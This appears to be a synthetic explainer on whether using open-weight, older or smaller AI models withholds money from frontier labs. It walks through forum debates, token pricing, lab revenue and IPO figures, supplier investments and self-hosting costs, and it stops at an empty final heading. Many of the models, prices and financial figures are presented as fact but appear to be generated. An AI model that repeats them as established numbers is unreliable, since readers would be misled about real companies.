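# Using open-weight, older or smaller AI models to avoid funding the frontier AI race

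## What does it mean to stop funding the frontier race?

Some people who use AI believe that the companies building the most capable systems are endangering the public, and they want to use AI without funding that work. One option is to boycott the newest general-purpose products and instead use an older or smaller model, a model that anyone can download and run, or a system built for one narrow task.

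Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and frontier labs are the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The labs mostly sell access to their models rather than the models themselves. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, while businesses more often connect their own software to the model and pay by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Labs also license their models to partners that build them into other products, and by early 2026 OpenAI had begun to run advertisements.

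The frontier race is the competition among these labs to build more capable models first. Training a model costs a great deal before the model earns anything, so labs raise money from investors who expect later sales. They spend it on chips and researchers and release a stronger model, which pressures their rivals to do the same. People who worry about catastrophic harm, up to and including human extinction, fear that the pace of this race leaves too little time to learn how the systems work and how to control them, and that every subscription speeds it up slightly.

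### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A buyer's options depend on how much of a model its maker releases. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Because the user never has a copy of the model, every request passes through a service run by the owner or a licensed partner, and the owner can meter and charge for it.

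An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of open-weight models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* defines the term more strictly than everyday usage does, also requiring the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Users can self-host an open-weight model, running it on hardware they own or rent, or they can pay an inference provider, a company that charges for access to models it runs, often ones made by other firms.

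A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. *Instella* (2025), a paper on one such model, gives OLMo and SmolLM as other examples. A more recent example is *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose developers published the training and evaluation code and a list from which anyone can download the datasets they used. The download page still asks users to accept an acceptable use policy. Models this open are less common. Of the 41 releases and groups of releases that *What Carries Forward?* (2026) selected for an audit of training disclosure, 27 offered only open weights and 14 were fully open.

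Openness is therefore a matter of degree, as OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* points out, and licences add their own conditions. Sources also define the terms differently. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), a comparison by a firm of software analysts, calls a model "fully open" if it carries a recognised open-source licence, even if nobody outside the company has seen the training data. That definition includes the models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which this report calls open-weight.

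### Where the idea was argued

The debate developed in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time, and on LessWrong, where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. OpenAI had just started selling ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month. One forum post listed three reasons for boycotting the paid service and three against, without a conclusion either way.

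One argument for a boycott is that subscribers pay a leading lab to improve the technology they fear. People who have given the product up may also find it easier to warn others about it. There is precedent in other movements, since animal advocates are usually vegetarian or vegan and some climate activists do not fly. Against a boycott, the post suggested that policy and safety research matter far more than one person's $20, that people who avoid the tools will understand them less well, and that people who are more productive with AI can earn more and give the money to safety work. A commenter added that much more money would come from Microsoft's plan to build OpenAI's models into everything it sold, and asked whether boycotters would give up Windows too.

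In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (16 March 2023), Jeffrey Ladish set out a plan to offset his subscription with donations. He expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and decided to give the same amount to two organisations that work on AI risk, $240 each. He called the labs' conduct reckless but still advised worried people to keep paying, whether or not they donated. He admitted that he had no principled reason for matching the payment dollar for dollar. A commenter on *Boycott OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong thread, thought that less than $1 a month would be enough, but conceded that they could not justify this belief either. One of Ladish's readers thought even a full match was too little, because safety research was short of ideas and talent more than money.

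Yoav Ravid asked the question in its general form in *How can I use AI without increasing AI-risk?*, posted to LessWrong on 28 November 2023. Ravid barely used AI and had come to feel revulsion at it, but thought that people who do not adopt the tools fall behind, and that if only those who worry about the risk hold back, careful people lose influence to careless ones. Answers in the thread included running open models on home hardware, using last year's models, and delaying the first payment for as long as possible. The thread also offered the reassurance that labs were probably selling below cost.

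After OpenAI dissolved its team for the long-term control of advanced AI, adekcz (2024) wrote in *Cancelling GPT subscription* on 20 May that paying the company had gone from debatable to unjustifiable. In *Using Older AI Models as a Form of Boycott*, Jacob1 (2025) asked on 21 July whether using only older models would avoid creating demand for new ones.

By far the largest campaign, the historian Rutger Bregman's appeal to leave ChatGPT, had other grounds. It cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump political fund and the company's work for the Pentagon. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* (NickLaing, 2026) described the appeal on 25 February 2026. The campaign's website soon counted 1.2 million participants, though a commenter noticed that the total appeared to include people who had ticked any of several boxes, only one of which was for cancelling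 a subscription. Many who left moved to another frontier lab, Anthropic, whose Claude rose to first place in Apple's app rankings, the magazine Dazed reported. Firms that changed models in 2026 mostly did so to save money, and the newsletter Interconnects describes very large savings once an open model can do a given task.

### The case, premise by premise

The argument for buying below the frontier depends on four premises: that frontier development imposes serious risk, that buying frontier models supports that development, that choosing a lower-tier model withdraws the support, and that the buyer can accept the drawbacks. Someone can accept one premise and reject the next.

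The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, records that several developers released new models with added safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This is enough for a cautious buyer to take the premise seriously, though it falls far short of showing that extinction is likely. The premise is about building ever stronger models, so a person can accept it and still think today's chatbots are harmless. Ravid held this view, and objected to "aiding teams/companies which develop them" and to adding to the pressure on everyone else to use AI.

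People disagree most about whether purchases support that development. Brendan Long, answering the LessWrong question *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, argued that they do not, because the big labs are not short of funds. If OpenAI needed another billion dollars, he argued, it would sell that much stock. A $20 subscription might raise the stock price very slightly, but that would only spare existing shareholders some dilution. This argument seems to overlook that a higher stock price makes capital cheaper, and cheaper capital pays for more training. A commenter on adekcz's post gave a probably better account, in which labs risk never earning back what training costs, and each subscriber improves their real and perceived ability to do so by one divided by the number of subscribers. For ChatGPT, that would be one fifty-millionth, since it had 50 million paying subscribers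 in late February 2026, according to Dazed.

adekcz thought this deserved attention, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm can still be large. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had already answered that reasoning in the comments on Ladish's post. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm *H*, that one subscription raises its probability by *p*, and that something else the same person could do, such as making a donation or taking a job in safety research, lowers it by *q*. Cancelling is then worth *pH* and the alternative *qH*. The ratio between them is *p*/*q*, so the size of the catastrophe cannot show that cancelling deserves effort which could go elsewhere. Nanda took *q* to be vastly larger than *p*. His reply is a reason not to agonise over a subscription, but it has much less force where switching takes ten minutes and doesn't displace anything else.

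Whether choosing a lower-tier model withdraws support from the frontier race depends on who receives the money. A customer who switches from a lab's newest model to its previous one is still paying that lab. In *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, Watts wanted a safety organisation to run an open model such as Qwen or Llama and collect the $15 to $25 a month that now goes to an AI company. The amount also matters. Long saw no harm in a personal subscription, but would consider "free-riding with open source models" if the sums paid to OpenAI were significant. By that reasoning, withdrawing support matters more for a large firm than for a private user.

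In 2023, Ladish thought it would be "quite bad for the world" if conscientious people gave up the tools, since they would lose ground in research and policy to people with fewer scruples. But people now give up much less by using models below the frontier than by abstaining. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, on an index that combines many tests. For cyber capabilities, the UK's AI institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Ravid's fear that careful people will disarm themselves is much less compelling if disarming means using models that are a few months behind. The fear still has some force for people whose work depends on the hardest tasks. Interconnects's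 writer, who follows open models closely, still pays for the best closed ones.

### Five kinds of support

A user gives a lab money and at least four other things, and a choice that ends one of these contributions can leave the rest in place.

Revenue is the simplest: a subscription, a bill for tokens, or the advertiser's payment for a free user's attention.

Free users give a lab evidence of demand to show investors, such as its number of users and how fast that number grows. Michael Dickens, commenting on NickLaing's post, leaned towards thinking free accounts are harmful because they raise a lab's usage figures. They also cut its profit, but the ability to raise money seemed to matter more at the time. Another commenter replied that free users also lower the share of users who pay, which might put investors off. Neither offered data. But if Bregman was right that OpenAI was spending $3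 for every $1 it earned, the company depended heavily on what investors believed, and a free user's contribution to its fundraising was far from zero.

Usage data and feedback help a lab improve its models. Users can often refuse to let the company train on their conversations, as one answer to Ravid recommended. This data may be becoming more valuable. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could build models that surpass open-weight ones in some abilities by training directly on their users' reactions, which the maker of a downloaded model never sees.

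Switching to an open-weight, older or smaller model almost never eliminates demand for computing hardware, because every model runs on chips. A firm that buys servers to host an open-weight model pays the same industry that supplies the frontier labs, though a person who runs a small model on a laptop bought for other reasons adds almost nothing to hardware demand.

The last is AI's reputation for usefulness. One participant in Ravid's thread would hide any use of AI, including open models, from everyone except people who would readily vote to shut the field down. Few people will go that far, but the reasoning is sound, because a colleague impressed by work done with an open-weight model may buy a frontier subscription.

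| Choice | Revenue to frontier labs | Evidence of demand for them | Usage data and feedback for them | Demand for hardware | AI's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid frontier subscription | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes | Yes |
| Free frontier account, training on chats refused | From advertising only | Yes, though it lowers the paying share | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model from an inference provider | None, unless a frontier lab's own cloud runs it | Little | Little | Yes | Yes |
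| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | None, if another company made the model | Little | None | Yes, if the user buys equipment for it | Yes, if others know |

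## Does an older or smaller model from a frontier lab still fund it?

Buyers who switch from a frontier lab's best model to one of its cheaper ones still pay the same company, and they pay it less only if they pay by the token. Claude Pro, Anthropic's basic subscription, costs $20 a month whichever model the subscriber picks, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a financial profile of the company. Small models need less computing to run, so the lab probably keeps more of the $20 when a subscriber picks one.

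### The bill for the same work

Labs charge one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). Take a firm that uses 100 billion input tokens and 20 billion output tokens a year. With prices per million tokens, its yearly bill is

100,000 × input price + 20,000 × output price.

Anthropic's strongest generally available model costs $8 for input and $40 for output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At those prices, input and output cost $800,000 each, for a total of $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same list price, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Until November, both labs charged $10 and $50 for their top models, and the same work cost $2 million. Forlini (2026) reported OpenAI's earlier price in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*.

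The table compares these prices with those of smaller and older models. Prices for the newer Claude models come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, prices for Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5 come from the early October list in Anthropic's *Pricing*, and prices for OpenAI's cheaper models come from Franzen (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Yearly bill | Rise in usage that cancels the saving from leaving Fable 5.2 |
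|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 / $75 | $3,000,000 | No saving |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $2,000,000 | No saving |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $1,600,000 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $800,000 | 2 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $400,000 | 4 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $200,000 | 8 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $20,000 | 80 times |

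A firm that moves from Fable 5.2 to Sonnet 5.5 cuts its payment by three quarters, and would have to use four times as many tokens for Anthropic to earn as much from it as before. If it was still paying $10 and $50, it would have to use five times as many. Moving to Haiku 5.5 cuts the payment by almost 99%.

Real savings are likely to be smaller. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts longer than 100,000 tokens, and a weak model may need several attempts at a task that a strong one finishes in one. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models do demanding work with fewer output tokens, which narrows the gap further for difficult jobs. A firm can also pay less while still using the frontier model, since Anthropic takes 50% off batches of work that customers can wait for.

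The effect of switching models depends heavily on the buyer's size. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue. The other 40 million or so paid an average of about $230. If the firm in the example moved to Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic would lose as much revenue as if 5,200 of these small customers left.

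### Why an older model may cost more

Last year's model is frequently not the cheaper choice in the table, though people who propose using it often assume it is. Work that costs $1.6 million on Anthropic's newest and strongest model costs $3 million on Opus 4.1. Haiku 4.5 costs ten times as much per token as the Haiku that replaced it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the new model counts the same long prompt as about 1.25 times as many tokens, so the true difference is closer to eightfold. In these cases the lab charged less for the new model without cutting the old model's price. Anyone who wants to send a lab less money would therefore do better to choose a model by its price than by its release date.

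Labs also retire old models, and customers using a closed model then have to move to a newer one or go elsewhere. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026 and commits to keeping it available only until 7 October 2027, though it may stay available longer. A buyer can therefore stay a year behind the newest models this way, but probably not three years.

### Small models made from large ones

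Labs make many small closed models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The small model learns to reproduce either the large model's answers to many prompts or the probabilities it gave to each possible next token, which carry more information. Rival developers can also distil a lab's models from the outside. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from its larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. A small model made this way is far cheaper to run, but the lab has to pay for the large one first.

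Sales of a small model distilled from a large one help repay the cost of training the large one. Suppose training costs *K*, and after the cost of serving customers the lab expects to earn *L* from the large model and *S* from the small models distilled from it. Training is profitable if *L* + *S* is greater than *K*. A customer who switches from the large model to a small one usually lowers *L* by more than they raise *S*. This weakens the case for training the next large model, but the customer is still helping to pay for it.

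Labs also build older and smaller models into their frontier products. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for subagent tasks, which are parts of a job that one model hands to another. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a cybersecurity or biology request to Fable 5.2, an older Opus model usually answers instead.

### What the lab does with the money

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Sacra reports that in the first nine months of the year, the company took in $33.2 billion in revenue and spent $18.8 billion, or 57 cents per dollar of revenue, on compute and infrastructure. Its total operating costs were about $34.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that these costs included about $2 billion in non-cash charges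 for matching employees' donations.

Anthropic's gross margin can't be worked out from the $18.8 billion alone. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a product, which for an AI lab is mainly the computing that answers customers' requests. The $18.8 billion also includes the computing Anthropic uses to develop new models, and doesn't show how much went to each. Subtracting all of it leaves 43% of revenue. If a third went on development, serving customers took $12.5 billion and left 62% of revenue. If two thirds did, serving customers took $6.3 billion and left 81%.

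It also leaves out other delivery costs. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic books the whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The lab keeps only part of such a payment, and its revenue looks larger than that of a company that counts only its own share.

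For someone worried about the race, the lab's plans for the money left after serving customers matter more than its exact margin. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if this fails. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. That is roughly four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a year of sales at that rate would fall just short of covering it.

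These contracts make lost revenue more damaging. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time while the company has to keep paying. In the short run, though, a drop in sales wouldn't necessarily slow training. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. If customers left, it could cut that spending first or use the idle chips for research.

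OpenAI has relied far more on investors than Anthropic has, if Bregman's figure of $3 spent for every $1 earned is right. Anthropic's operating costs this year were about $1.04 for every $1 earned. At OpenAI's ratio, customers pay for a third of the company's spending, and investors or lenders pay for the rest. Losing a customer then directly removes only a small part of the budget, and may matter more through its effect on investors and lenders.

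### How revenue brings in capital

Investors buy shares in a lab because they expect profits later, and fast-growing sales are their best evidence. They usually look at annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic's was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In February the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By May, with sales growing much faster, it could raise $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In November it went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

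A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its total number of shares, but the company receives cash only for the new shares it sells. The November sale raised $81.3 billion, about 5% of the $1.5 trillion valuation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders planned to sell about 24 million of the 825 million shares on offer, and Anthropic would receive nothing for those, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the pricing.

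These figures give a rough estimate of how much capital a customer's payments attract. Sacra put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, so investors valued the company at about 19 times its annual sales. Selling 5% of the company at that multiple brings in about one dollar of cash for each dollar of annual revenue. The firm that moved from Fable 5.2 to Sonnet 5.5 would reduce Anthropic's sales by $1.2 million a year. If the valuation fell in proportion, it would drop by about $22 million, and a 5% share sale that year would raise about $1.2 million less. Share prices don't follow sales this mechanically, but the estimate suggests that revenue's effect on fundraising can be about as large as the revenue itself. That is a larger effect than Brendan Long allowed for when he argued that a subscription only spares existing shareholders some dilution.

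Long also argued that the big labs are not short of funds, and this looks more convincing now than when he wrote it. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in late October, before the share sale. Its customers had been covering most of its running costs. A company with that much cash will not cancel a training run because some firms chose a cheaper model this year, but it may sign smaller contracts for later years if it expects many more firms to switch.

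### Do heavy users cost the lab more than they pay?

If labs sell access below cost, as someone suggested in reply to Ravid, a heavy user costs the company more than they pay. A person worried about funding the race could then subscribe without guilt, or even do some good by using the service as much as possible.

Labs are unlikely to be losing money on customers who pay by the token. These customers provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue also exceeded its entire compute and infrastructure expense, including development, by more than $14 billion. Customers as a group therefore paid well over the cost of the computing that served them, even if a few large contracts lost money. Falling prices may reflect lower costs rather than sales at a loss. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it could halve some prices in September because running the models and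 reusing text they had already processed had become cheaper. That is OpenAI's own explanation, but it fits Anthropic's accounts.

The argument can work for a flat subscription. The lab loses money on a subscriber when *cU* is greater than *F*, where *F* is the monthly fee, *U* is the value at list prices of the tokens the subscriber uses, and *c* is the cost of serving those tokens as a fraction of their list price. Anthropic's Max plan costs up to $200 a month, which at list prices would buy 25 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens on Opus 5.5. If serving costs half the list price, the lab loses money only when the subscriber uses more than twice that much. Someone who runs coding agents all day may do so, but someone who asks a few questions a day will use far less. Anthropic also limits what each plan includes and charges for use beyond the limit, which caps its loss on any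 one subscriber.

Someone trying to make a lab lose money in this way would also have to avoid small models. At list prices, the same tokens cost a fortieth as much on Haiku 5.5 as on Opus 5.5, so a subscriber who conscientiously picks the smallest model is very likely profitable for the lab.

Free users who see no advertisements cost the lab money. According to Sacra, OpenAI has tested advertising in ChatGPT's free tier and in Go, a cheap subscription, while Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of Claude. But the cost of a free user can be tiny. Someone who uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens a month, on a model priced like Haiku 5.5, gets 20 cents' worth at list prices. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026 and 50 million paying subscribers in February, so perhaps one user in twenty pays. A lab can afford many free users at 20 cents a month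 if a few of them later buy a $20 plan.

### Does it help to start paying later?

Someone else in Ravid's thread gave the labs no money and planned to hold out as long as possible. They argued that if OpenAI needs four generations of products to become very profitable, and each contributes equally to its success, a customer who starts paying only in the fourth has withheld 75% of the support they could have given. They thought this customer would lose little by waiting, because the fourth generation would be by far the most useful.

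The 75% figure gives each generation equal weight. Weighting by Anthropic's revenue lowers it considerably, because that revenue grew so quickly. Revenue was about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the next three quarters. If each quarter represents one generation, and a firm's spending would have grown in step with the lab's sales, a firm that paid only in the last quarter withheld 52% of what it would otherwise have spent over the four.

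With faster growth the share falls further. If revenue multiplies by *g* from each generation to the next, the share withheld is

(1 + *g* + *g*²) / (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³).

This gives 75% when *g* is 1 and 47% when *g* is 2. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times its revenue in the same months of 2025. If a generation lasts a year and revenue keeps growing at that rate, holding out for the first three generations withholds less than 8%.

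By contrast, an individual's $20 subscription fee stays the same as the lab grows, so waiting until the last of the four quarters to pay does withhold 75% of the dollars. But $20 was about eight times as large a share of Anthropic's sales in late 2025 as in the third quarter of 2026. If each payment is weighted by its share of the lab's revenue at the time, waiting withheld 93%.

Whether early revenue deserves the extra weight depends partly on how companies grow. A young lab has to show investors that people will pay for its product, and early customers tend to stay and buy more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. A firm that had never become a customer would have withheld that growth as well. However, investors were supplying most of the money in those years. Anthropic's 2025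 revenue was $4.6 billion, while a single funding round that September raised $13 billion, and investors that eager would probably have made up for a few missing customers. Early payments likely did count for more per dollar, but by less than the eightfold difference in their share of sales.

The argument also leaves out every generation after the fourth. If ten more follow and the customer pays for all of them, the customer has skipped 3 of 14 generations, or 21%. The person in the thread avoided this problem by assuming that such a successful company would no longer notice one customer's choices. That may well be true of OpenAI and Anthropic by now, but then it applies equally to a private user deciding today whether to cancel. Buyers who always stay one generation behind gain even less from the delay, because they skip one round of payments at the start and then pay the same lab for every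 later generation.

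## What does running an open-weight model cost, and who is paid?

Customers of a closed lab pay that lab even when they use its older or smaller models. With an open-weight model, the buyer doesn't have to pay the developer, but still has to pay someone for the chips that run it. The money can go to the model's developer, an independent inference provider, a large cloud company, or whoever sells the buyer a machine.

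### Who gets the money

Many developers of open-weight models also sell access to them, and their customers help pay for the developer's next model. Buying access from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, gives the American frontier labs nothing, but it may still fund the race, depending on how far behind a company must be to count as outside it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. A company that close puts real pressure on the leaders, so someone who objects to the race itself has only a weak reason to pay Moonshot rather than OpenAI.

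Other developers of open-weight models have more direct links to frontier AI. Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models, Gemma and gpt-oss, and Alibaba sells closed Qwen models alongside the open ones, according to Epoch AI. The strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Amazon Ergo, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

Fireworks and Together are two of the independent inference providers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for businesses handled at the end of March. The provider keeps the fee unless the licence or a separate agreement requires it to give the model's developer a share. Much of the fee goes on chips, which providers buy or rent, often from neoclouds, smaller firms that buy Nvidia chips and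 rent out the computing. Even a provider with no link to any lab therefore usually passes money on to Nvidia, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out open-weight models through their clouds. Google develops Gemini, so a buyer who runs a Chinese open-weight model on Google's cloud is still paying a frontier lab. Amazon and Microsoft train models too, and both own shares in Anthropic. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

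People who run a model on their own machine pay a retailer and a chipmaker once for the hardware, then keep paying an electricity company for power. None of these companies is likely to be training a frontier model, but the chipmaker probably owns part of a company that is.

### Ties between suppliers and labs

Anthropic disclosed many of its ties to other companies when it went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven suppliers bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the public one, and that five of them already sell it chips or computing. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of shares, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). The table combines Zinner's account with figures from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg,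 2026) and 2025 deals from *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

| Supplier | Investment in Anthropic | What Anthropic buys |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion so far; owns 14.6% | At least $110 billion of computing, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | About $33 billion, including $10 billion in November 2026; owns 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion of computing, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Commitment of up to $5 billion in November 2025; more shares in November 2026 | $30 billion of cloud computing, agreed in November 2025 |
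| Nvidia | Commitment of up to $10 billion in November 2025; $10 billion in the November 2026 sale | Chips, directly or through partners |
| AMD | $2.5 billion in November 2026, from a commitment of up to $5 billion | Chips; further investment depends on their delivery |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion in November 2026 | Computing equipment, with an offer of financing |
| Micron and TSMC | Smaller amounts in November 2026 | No direct contract; they make memory and chips for the whole industry |

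The new shares carry no vote on general matters, so the suppliers profit from Anthropic's success without controlling the company. Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for more shares, and exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

The size of these stakes overstates how much of a buyer's money reaches the labs. Amazon's shares in Anthropic entitle it to part of Anthropic's future profits, but they don't give Anthropic a share of Amazon's cloud revenue. Amazon supplies capital only when it invests, and it has invested $18 billion, far less than the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Renting an Amazon server to run Qwen adds to the cash Amazon can use to invest and build data centres, but very little of the fee is likely to reach Anthropic.

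Lichtenberg reports that customers who bought Claude through a cloud company's marketplace supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026. In 2023 their share was 11%. A firm that sets up an open-weight model with one of these companies can add Claude to the same account, which makes it easy to start paying Anthropic again.

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*. Its revenue in the last three of those months was $115.8 billion. If revenue was as high in each of the two earlier quarters, Nvidia spent about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue this way. The true share was probably higher, because sales were growing fast. Nvidia says these investments focus on frontier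 labs, firms that finance infrastructure, and other private companies.

At 17 cents per dollar, a $2,500 graphics card would correspond to about $420 of share purchases, only some of them in labs. The effect of one extra sale is probably smaller, because additional profit may well go to Nvidia's shareholders instead. The company spent another $61.2 billion buying back its own shares over the same nine months and has $227.3 billion left for further buybacks. Graphics cards for home computers are also a minor part of its business. Nvidia reported that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its latest quarterly revenue, which leaves 7% for everything else.

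Choosing another brand of chip barely helps. AMD, Nvidia's best-known rival, now owns part of Anthropic too. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, but they are Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing. TSMC manufactures processors for Apple as well as for Nvidia and AMD, and Micron makes memory for ordinary computers, so buying almost any new machine sends a little money to an Anthropic shareholder.

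Buying used hardware avoids the ties more fully, because the money goes to the previous owner, but not completely. Good resale prices make new cards more attractive, and the seller may spend the money on an upgrade. The cleanest choice is to run a small model on a computer the buyer already owns, where the only added cost is electricity. Using an independent host avoids paying the labs and the large clouds if the host doesn't rent its chips from one of them, but chipmakers are still paid.

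### The cost of self-hosting

The cost of running a model on rented or purchased hardware follows from a short formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour.

Rent is the same whether the machine is busy or idle, so the result depends heavily on utilisation, the share of time the machine has work to do. The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, a server with eight of them costs $21.92 an hour to rent.

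DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its servers, with eight H800 chips (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market), generated an average of about 14,800 tokens a second, or 53.3 million an hour. At that speed, a million tokens would cost 41 cents on the rented server if it were in use all the time. If it were in use only 10% of the time, it would produce an average of 5.3 million tokens an hour for the same rent, and a million would cost $4.11.

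DeepSeek was then charging $2.19 per million output tokens for its R1 model. At October's rent, a buyer would have to keep the server busy about 19% of the time to match that price. In practice the threshold is higher, because a firm with one or two servers could not match the speed DeepSeek reached by spreading its models over many servers and keeping them busy with a huge number of users. The calculation also leaves out the cost of processing prompts and the wages of the people who keep the server running.

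Few buyers would keep a server busy for close to 19% of the year. The firm in the earlier example, with its 20 billion output tokens a year, would use this server for only 375 hours, or 4% of the year. It would probably have to rent more than one, because Amazon Ergo's roughly 1.1 trillion parameters need 1,100 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total. Two servers would cost about $384,000 a year, roughly what the firm would pay Anthropic for Sonnet 5.5 and a quarter of what it would pay for Fable 5.2.

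A hosted model of similar quality could cost more than self-hosting. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a combined index in September, at 30% of the price. The firm's bill for Fable 5.1 was $2 million, so if Fable 5 cost the same, the open model would cost about $600,000. Self-hosting would then save $216,000, although the wages of one or two engineers could cancel that saving.

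Smaller open-weight models are far cheaper to use through a host. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists Llama 4 Scout at 10 cents per million input tokens and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at 14 cents. A host can charge so little partly because work from many customers keeps its machines busy. A firm whose servers are idle 96% of the time pays for far more hardware per token. Buyers who self-host to avoid supporting the industry may therefore rent more Nvidia chips than if they had shared a host's.

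Rents also vary a lot. In the same October week, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, which would raise the cost at full utilisation from 41 to 53 cents. GMI Cloud, which rents them for $2.00, warns that the lowest listings often leave out guaranteed availability or full network speed. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows that the median price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Older chips cost less to rent and attract less demand from labs, but they are slower and usually have less memory, so the price per token may not fall with the rent.

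Large groups of chips can be hard to get at any price. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Cloutier and colleagues work, compares renting a cluster in 2026 to trying to buy drugs. A private user with a single card doesn't have this problem. Before electricity, a $2,500 card that lasts three years costs about 10 cents an hour if it runs constantly, but $2.28 an hour if it runs for one hour a day.

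### How far behind are open-weight models?

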